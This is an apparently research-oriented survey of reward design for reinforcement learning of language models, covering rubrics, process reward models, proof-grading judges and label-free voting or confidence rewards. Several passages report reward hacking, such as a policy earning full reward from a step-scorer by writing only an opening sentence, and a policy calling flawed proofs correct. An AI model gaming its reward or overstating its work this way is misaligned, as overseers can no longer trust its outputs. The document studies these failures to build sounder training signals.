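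Omissions in a rubric can be hard to notice without a deliberate attack. In a small test, *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) used a model-written rubric to select one of five answers to each of 18 tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one acceptable answer, the selected answer was always acceptable. Training compares far more responses and reinforces whatever scores well, so a rubric that passes this test may still fail in training.

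A rubric can also change as the policy trains. In Ding, Huang and colleagues' *EvoRubrics* (2026), one model acts as both policy and rubric writer, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. At every step, the policy writes several responses, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every response against every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The rubric writer is rewarded for rubrics that separate the responses, contain varied criteria, resemble a trusted rubric and help the policy improve its answers. This reward encourages the rubric writer to find new criteria as the policy learns to meet the old ones.

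Training Qwen3-4B with changing rubrics raised the share of available points it earned on difficult HealthBench cases from 22.5% to 36.6%, while training on the dataset's fixed rubrics raised it to 27.8%. On general instruction following, the share of requests it fully satisfied rose from 47.8% to 53.9% with changing rubrics but fell to 32.5% with fixed ones.

Without a trusted rubric, the rubric writer can drift towards a narrow idea of quality that the policy then learns to satisfy. When Ding and colleagues removed the trusted rubric, the model still scored 34.0% on the difficult HealthBench cases, but it fully met only 34.5% of the general requests. Its score on a second medical benchmark fell from 56.0% to 41.7%.

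Changing the criteria can fill in omissions, but the judge can still misread the criteria. A criterion that the judge marks inconsistently may look useful to the rubric writer because it spreads out the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from learning that judge's scoring tendencies. Measuring how much would require a panel like Mahmoud and colleagues'. Each experiment also ran only once.

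## Grading proofs and reasoning steps without an answer key

A mathematical proof can contain every idea an expert would list in a rubric and still fail because one step doesn't follow from the step before it. So a judge has to check the argument itself, often without a reference proof. The same difficulty arises on questions with a checkable answer if the trainer also wants the reasoning to be sound.

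### Right answers with poor reasoning

Suppose a response tries a formula on three small cases, assumes it always holds, and arrives at the right number. An answer matcher accepts the response, and GRPO then reinforces the unjustified assumption along with the rest of it. Gupta and Joshi count such a response as a false positive if the true reward is for valid reasoning.

Training on answers might still improve the reasoning, since sound reasoning usually leads to right answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much the model's answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. If the full reasoning has $T$ tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's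 final answer after the first $k$ of them, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that is equally sure of its answer at the start and at the end scores zero, however much it writes in between.

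They also measured sufficiency, meaning whether the reasoning leads another reader to a definite answer. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini use what remained to answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scored 1 if the two answers matched and 0 otherwise.

During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Written reasoning was probably unnecessary on such tasks. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a copy trained to answer immediately was about 5 points more accurate on average than the version that reasoned, but it was 18 points less accurate on the other tasks.

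On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from o3-mini before RLVR. After RLVR, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, without using examples or lowering accuracy.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. An argument with a false step can score well on both if the model relies on the argument and another reader draws the same conclusion from it, so a trainer who wants valid steps has to grade the steps themselves.

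### Scoring each step

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. It is trained on solutions with a label on every step, and these labels can come from several sources.

People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used collection of solutions to mathematics problems. Labelling by hand is slow and error-prone, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Math-Shepherd among the methods that label steps automatically. Math-Shepherd has a model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from step 3 but only one of eight from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The method needs answers for the problems used to train the PRM, but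 not for those the PRM scores later. However, its labels measure whether a solution can still succeed, which isn't quite the same as whether a step is valid, because a strong model may recover from an error and a valid step may lead to a dead end.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on these labels beat PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks. The experiment included no PRM trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so some of the improvement may come from training on proofs instead of calculations. All the examples of bad steps come from mistakes by one model, Claude. *LeanPRM* suggests using these PRMs as a training reward but does not test this.

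Lean can also supply the reward directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual steps of formal proofs. For logic problems in ordinary language, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) gives credit for a conclusion only if a formal check shows that it follows from its premises. This improved accuracy on three benchmarks. Both methods avoid a learned scorer, but they work only when each step has a formal version.

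### Step scores as the reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each response, so the trainer must combine the step scores. Common choices are the last score, the lowest score and their product. The product penalises long solutions, because ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60. With the product, one mistaken low score can also make the reward very low for an otherwise good response.

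The larger risk is that the policy learns to raise its score from the process reward model (PRM) without getting better at solving problems. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from AIME 2024 with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

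On new problems, the trained model's responses received an average reward of 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model's. When the trained model's responses were rephrased without changing the mathematics, their average fell to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the model was still getting nearly every training problem wrong.

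A PRM from Qwen failed in a simpler way. It looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step in the response. Within 100 training steps, the policy was getting the full reward by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematics, so the PRM had no error to find. Judges that compare responses with a reference answer have accepted very similar openers. The policy was a small model and the AIME problems were extremely hard for it, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them. Easier problems might have delayed the collapse.

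In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained on the easier MATH problems, using the product of the same Qwen PRM's step scores as the reward. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 31.16% on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, compared with 71.11% for a copy trained with an ordinary answer matcher. With 7 billion parameters, the two rewards gave almost the same result, 92.00% and 92.33%. The larger policy may have been able to earn high step scores by solving the problems, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that a PRM trained beforehand loses accuracy during a run as the policy's responses change.

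### Using step scores only when every response fails

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the answer matcher when the matcher accepts some responses in a group and rejects others. It uses the PRM only when every response fails, a case in which ordinary GRPO would learn nothing. This happens often; before training, the small policy earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH prompts and 82.9% of prompts from a harder collection.

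VeriGate doesn't combine the step scores into one reward for the response. Let $r_{i,k}$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Each step is credited with its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the method then normalises these totals across the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the totals. Suppose a group has two wrong responses, a stronger one with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and a weaker one with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the stronger response and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for the weaker one. The advantages are +1.94, +0.42 and −0.93 for the stronger response and +0.08, −0.59 and −0.93 for the weaker one. The update reinforces the high-scoring first two steps of the stronger response and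 discourages the last step of both.

If scores are never negative, the formula tends to give early steps higher advantages, even in a poor response, because it adds up more scores for them. Responses with many steps benefit in the same way, which could encourage padding.

The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. AMC is a set of problems from American school competitions, and the last column averages six mathematics benchmarks.

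| Training reward | GSM8K | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | 71.1 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Product, only when every response fails | 71.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every prompt | 67.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

Most of the recovery came from restricting the PRM to failed groups, which raised the average from 10.0 to 26.7 even with the crude product. VeriGate's way of crediting steps added another 1.1 points. VeriGate beats the answer matcher by 3.0 points here, with over two-thirds of that gain from AMC, and by 1.6 points with the larger policy. Agrawal and colleagues describe these gains as about 20% and 12% because they average the relative improvement on each benchmark. A rise on AIME from 6.67 to 10.00, which is one more problem out of 30, therefore counts as 50%.

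The PRM's errors still matter in the failed groups, where its scores determine which wrong responses are reinforced. On a selection of hard prompts, a different PRM gave responses from the VeriGate policy an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the policy trained on the product. This suggests that VeriGate leads to less exploitation of flaws specific to one PRM, but both policies answered under 2% of those prompts correctly. VeriGate also needs an answer key to detect when every response has failed, so it can't be used to train a model to write proofs.

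### Teaching a judge to find faults in proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek-AI trained a judge to grade whole proofs without a reference proof or a formal version of the proof. They then used the judge to build the reward for training a policy to write proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, and had a model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap received 0. The judge learned by reinforcement learning to read a problem and a proof, describe any faults, and give a score $s'$. If the experts' score was $s$, the judge's reward was

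$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that its output had the required format.

This reward gives the judge no incentive to find the real error in a proof. If a proof deserves 0 because its induction fails, the judge can score it 0, blame a valid inequality, and still receive full reward. A policy that later used the judge's comments to fix its proof would then work on the wrong step.

To close the loophole, experts also scored a sample of the judge's analyses. They checked whether the reported faults existed and whether those faults justified the score. DeepSeek-AI trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's score:

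$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis with the right score but an invented fault now earns no reward if the meta-verifier gives it 0. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier's scores were also part of the judge's reward, so some of the rise could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The final judge was also trained to do the meta-verifier's job, so one model could both look for faults and check reported ones.

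### Rewarding a policy for admitting faults

A model that can find the faults in its own proof can try to fix them before it finishes. DeepSeek-AI found that when its policy was asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge could easily find flaws.

The company therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The policy writes a proof, then an analysis in the same form as the judge's, ending with a score $s'$. If $s$ is the judge's score for the proof and the format is correct, the reward is

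$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the policy's analysis of its own proof. A proof worth 0.5 earns 0.38 from the first term. If the policy admits that the proof is worth 0.5 and describes the faults accurately, it earns the full 0.24 from the second term and 0.62 in total. If it claims that the proof is perfect, the second term is at most 0.12 and the total at most 0.50. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case.

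| Judge's score for the proof | Policy claims 1 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Improving the proof always earns a higher reward than admitting its faults. An honest report of a failed proof earns 0.24, while even a false claim of perfection about a half-right proof earns at least 0.38. The honesty term has the most influence on problems that are too hard for the policy. If every proof in a group scores 0, the rewards differ only because of the self-assessments, so GRPO trains the policy to recognise its failures. The policy would learn nothing from such a group if the reward depended on the proof alone.

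The formula doesn't reward caution under uncertainty. Suppose the policy thinks a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and will otherwise score 0. If the analysis gets full marks each time, claiming 1 earns an average of 0.144 from the second term, claiming 0.5 earns 0.12 and claiming 0 earns 0.096. The policy therefore does best by claiming 1 whenever it thinks 1 is likelier than 0. Under the Brier score, which is used for forecasting, it would do best by reporting 60%.

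"Honesty" here also means agreement with the judge. If the judge misses a type of error, a policy that also misses it earns full reward for both the proof and its assessment of the proof.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the policy improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, which the judge could miss. The judge therefore needed to train on newly marked proofs, but these took experts longer to mark. DeepSeek-AI automated the marking using the judge and the meta-verifier.

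For each new proof, the judge writes many independent analyses. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier reviews that analysis several times, and it counts only if most reviews confirm it. The lowest score from any analysis becomes the proof's label if enough confirmed analyses gave that score. If no fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

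Repeated analysis can find errors that a single reading would usually miss. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, then with 16 analyses, at least one finds it 97% of the time and at least two find it 86% of the time. Requiring more confirmed analyses protects good proofs against false alarms but leaves more proofs undecided. The method works because it is easier to check whether a reported error is real than to find one unaided.

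The analyses are not independent, because the same model writes them all. If that model can't detect a particular error, 16 analyses are no better than one. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next judge is trained to accept the error. DeepSeek-AI used only automatic labels in the last two rounds of training. It says that the labels agreed well with expert judgments when checked, but it gives no error rate.

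Each round trained the judge first and then started the policy from the judge's parameters. The next judge started from a model fine-tuned to do both jobs.

### The competition results and who graded them

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for 83.3% of the points. It solved four problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another, for 73.8%. Both scores are at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90.

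Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge's scores. Experts at DeepSeek-AI also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The model beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close on the harder half.

The competition scores required a great deal of computation after training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, selected the best proofs, and revised them to fix the reported faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore measure the model and its judging together, and the model may do much worse in a single attempt. They also provide some evidence that the judging is reliable, because the problems that experts marked as fully solved were ones whose proofs had passed all 64 checks.

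Other results in the paper rely on DeepSeek-AI's own judge. The model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese secondary-school competition, but the grader was the final version of the judge used to train it. The same judge was used to measure how much repeated revision improved proofs for 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The size of these gains is uncertain, as in earlier experiments where the training judge also graded the test.

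### Smaller judges with a marking scheme

A judge needs less skill when a marking scheme already sets out what earns points. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad-level problems, each with its own marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which award up to 7 points. One scheme gives 1 point for a certain inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps the score for some incomplete arguments.

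With these schemes, the open 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B could act as the judge. In preliminary tests, it graded nearly as well as a version six times larger. The Qwen3 models the researchers tried could not apply all the criteria reliably. Because the judge awards partial credit, incomplete proofs in the same group can still receive different rewards. The researchers had also removed problems on which the policy always failed, and when it made 16 attempts at each remaining problem, it failed every attempt on only 2 to 3% of them.

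Before this training, the policy learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including some wrong ones. The final model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench in a single attempt. It reached 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro, when it could reason for up to 2 million tokens per problem and periodically summarise its progress. The marking schemes have the usual weakness of model-written rubrics, and one built around a single solution may give too few points to a valid proof that uses a different approach.

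An open system has since reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 IMO, with 30 of 42 points. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce two specialised versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. These two models and the original write, check and revise proofs in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. As with DeepSeekMath-V2's results, the system achieved this score with a long search, so the score doesn't measure how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

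### How accurately models grade proofs

These systems can check a proof dozens of times before submitting it in a competition, but a training run may have to grade millions of proofs with far fewer checks on each. The accuracy of each check therefore matters more in training.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had already graded, counting only full marks as correct. They report balanced accuracy $B$, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It has a simple relation to Youden's $J$:

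$$J=2B-1$$

The weakest model, Qwen3.5-35B, had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 87.7%, which gives $J$ values of about 0.53 and 0.75. If the errors were random, both judges would train a policy in the right direction, though more slowly than a perfect judge would.

But the errors follow patterns. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger ones, while the two groups' rates of rejecting good proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models sometimes repeated a proof's invalid inference as if it were sound, and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves and then gave the proof credit for it. A policy could exploit the second error by leaving out the hardest part of every proof, and a rule against omissions might not help if the judge fills them in without detecting them.

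Naik and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that makes use of this habit. It tells the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. They combined this kind of specialised instruction with a general grading prompt, called the judge 12 times per proof, and accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were positive. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times from 76.8% to 92.0%. With a strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checking, the models caught nearly every flawed proof but rejected so many good ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

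Partial credit is harder to award than a pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in official solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. When models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the researchers took each model's most frequent grade from 16 attempts, every model's agreement with the experts was below 0.70. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

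The 0.53 is the more relevant comparison for DeepSeekMath-V2's judge, which works without either aid, though that judge uses a coarser three-level score and was not included in the study. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on artificial errors raised its agreement from 0.36 to 0.47 with a marking scheme, but without one its agreement rose from −0.11 to only 0.06. Ospanov and colleagues got a larger gain with a marking scheme, which their method requires, raising Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63. They had a model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were, concentrating on the grades that seemed most plausible.

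Model judges also tend to accept too many proofs in university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which draws on more than 1,000 hours of expert grading, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human graders passed 67.7%. The models in these tests are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may grade better. But a policy as strong as its judge may make errors that are harder to find than the ones in these benchmarks.

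Measures of overall agreement can hide a change that would be useful for training. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a structured grading procedure cut false positives on ordinary-language proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also raised false negatives, and agreement with human graders did not improve. The procedure would have been little help for marking exams, but it might still be preferable for training, because a policy can usually learn to write proofs that a strict judge accepts, while it may learn to leave gaps when the judge is lenient.

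## Rewards from the policy's own agreement or confidence

A trainer with no reference answers, rubrics or capable judge can still reward the policy for agreeing with itself or for being confident.

### Voting on the answer

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), the policy answers each question 64 times and the most common final answer becomes the label. If $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$, its reward is

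$$r_i=\mathbf{1}\Big[a_i=\arg\max_a\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a]\Big]$$

Responses that give the winning answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The name comes from the training data, which are the test questions without their answers.

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. But the Qwen model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

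The AIME result is puzzling because only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct at the start of training. However, 92% of the rewards were correct, because a wrong label still gives the right reward to any wrong answer that differs from it. Suppose the policy answers a question ten times. Two responses share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The shared answer becomes the label, so the seven correctly earn 0 and only the other three rewards are wrong. Answers were also scattered in the real run, where the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

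This explains the 92% but doesn't fully explain why the model learns. For a model that solves 12.9% of problems, a grader that rejected everything would be right about 87% of the time. In the group of ten, GRPO gives the two responses with the shared wrong answer an advantage of +2 and every other response −0.5, including the correct one. Youden's $J$ for that group is $0-2/9\approx-0.22$, so on average the update favors wrong responses over the correct one.

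The correctly labeled problems must therefore outweigh the mislabeled ones. One plausible reason is that correct answers to different problems often come from the same methods, while wrong answers have less in common. Li, Pandey and Chen's experiment showed that training can suppress wrong answers that differ between prompts. The labels can also improve as the policy does. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on AMC problems was more than 20 points higher than the score of its majority answers before training.

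Some of the gain from TTRL probably has little to do with reasoning. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model initially scored 25.9%, lower than on problems two levels harder, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens. After TTRL, it scored 71.2% and its responses averaged 624 tokens. It had most likely learned to stop and state its answer properly. Even random rewards have raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's score on this benchmark.

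### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards don't, because they use the probabilities the policy assigns to each next token. He and colleagues compare several. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same chance:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

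Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which grows as two distributions move apart. The entropy reward instead penalises uncertainty directly:

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a policy that splits its probability 90 to 10 gets a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy reward of −0.33. With an even split, it gets 0 and −0.69. Both rewards favour the first policy, whether or not its likelier token leads to a correct answer.

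### Why these rewards stop working

He and colleagues argue that all such rewards sharpen the policy, meaning that they concentrate probability on responses it was already likely to give. The argument is simplest for voting. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty. If training maximised the reward completely while the label stayed fixed, the new probability would be

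$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct. If that factor is 3, the answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.67, then 0.86, then 0.95 over three updates. A real training step makes only part of this change, but repeated steps produce the same result.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. That was nearly true when He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's most likely response was correct for only three of the problems. But problems affect one another through the shared parameters. In another test, they trained the model on single problems where its highest-reward response was usually wrong, and it learned to solve two problems outside the training set. Sharpening can therefore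 correct mistakes, but only where the policy's confidence already favours the right answer.

The gains don't last on a large training set. He et al. trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with voting and four confidence rewards. Voting at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi note that in one of these runs the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. He et al. tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, but even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

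The rewards failed in different ways. With voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards based on average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average. Length normalisation might fix the short responses, but the reward still wouldn't measure correctness.

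Updating the scorer along with the policy doesn't reliably help. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which the policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy kept working for all 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, self-certainty still collapsed.

### The exception for small sets

Stability depended strongly on the size of the training set. He et al. trained with voting for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO-17k, and the policy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved scores on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. This helps explain why TTRL worked on small test sets.

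He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was just 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. The policy's answers to the 32 problems soon agreed almost completely, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from, so a simpler explanation may be that training largely stopped.

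They also chose 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. This gain is better evidence that the model had unused ability than that majority voting provides good training labels.

### Collapse as a measure of starting knowledge

The time a policy takes to collapse varies widely between models. He et al. define the model collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. By then the policy almost always gives a wrong answer and rewards it. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR on true answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the usual measure, which is how much a model's score rises when it gets 256 attempts at a problem instead of one.

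A trainer choosing a base model could therefore run this test on each candidate. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the tests used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full RLVR runs. He and colleagues say that the method needs no true answers, but their definition of collapse counts correct rewards, which requires true answers. A trainer without them would need another sign of collapse.

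### Problems lost behind a rising average

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through TTRL runs with three models. They counted a problem as learned if the share of correct responses rose from below 15% to at least 50%, and as degraded if it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points. Overall, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were newly learned.

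These definitions exaggerate the imbalance. A problem that falls from 80% to 55% counts as degraded, but one that rises from 20% to 90% doesn't count as learned. The most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, is also hard to interpret because the reported score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though 53.8% of problems degraded and 0.2% were learned. The average should have dropped, so the score may have been measured earlier in the run than these counts. Qwen2.5-7B is a more convincing example. Its score rose from 77.2% to 81.0% while 13.8% of problems degraded, which can happen if the model becomes more consistent on problems it could mostly solve already.

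On the degraded problems, the correct answer and a wrong one often competed early in training. Once the wrong answer won the vote, the update penalised the correct one, which tilted the next vote further towards the wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness in theory, since a vote keeps only the most common answer and discards the rest of the distribution.

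Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that can be computed without the true answers: the flip rate, or the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. A high flip rate means the majority answers are still unstable, and a sudden drop means the policy has settled on one answer, right or wrong. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while labels are unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and often skips problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant. For the Llama model on MATH-500, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% (counting smaller declines as well), but it still couldn't identify which answers were correct.

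### Merging responses into a reference

Voting doesn't work for a request such as advice on managing high blood pressure, because no two responses will be the same. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the original policy to reconcile a group of responses into a new one, which serves as the reference answer. Unlike a vote, this merged response can combine a correct step from one response with a correct conclusion from another. Its answer differed from the majority's on 5 to 15% of questions, and it was sometimes right when every response in the group was wrong.

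For open-ended tasks, the frozen copy then turns the merged response into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria. For the blood-pressure question, these might include whether a response suggests changes to diet and exercise, recommends seeing a doctor and avoids a definite diagnosis. A separate judge model checks each response against the rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria met. The extra computation per prompt is one merged response, one rubric and a short judgment of each response on each criterion.

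Jayalath and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench conversations and tested them on 500 other conversations using physicians' rubrics. A single response from a trained model was at least as good as a merged response from the original model and used about a ninth of the computation. On MATH-500, where the method rewarded responses whose final answer matched the merged response's, it did as well as the best existing label-free methods.

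Freezing the copy that writes the rubrics is a sensible precaution, because training went badly when Mei and colleagues let each round's policy write the next round's rubrics. But freezing doesn't add knowledge, so the rubric will omit a dangerous drug interaction if none of the responses mentions it and the frozen copy hasn't learned about it. The method also stops improving the policy once the responses become alike. It doesn't need human references, but it still needs a separate judge to grade the responses.

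### A proof for the winning answer

Sampling more answers can correct a majority vote that was wrong by chance, but not one that is wrong because the policy's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that one kind of label error generally cannot be found or corrected without outside supervision. Several experiments suggest that a small amount of supervision may be enough.

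*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses an answer by a vote among eight responses and checks only that answer in Lean, so each group needs one check instead of up to eight. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

A failed check doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because the translation into Lean or the search for a proof may have failed. JURY-RL then ranks the remaining responses by how common their answers are within that group. Suppose four responses give the winning answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. With the paper's settings, the reward is about +0.086 for the second answer, −0.248 for the third and −0.003 for the unproved winner. The method therefore mostly moves the policy towards the second answer, which may also be wrong.

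The researchers trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives their average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Plain majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, or the majority if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof check, or nothing if it fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
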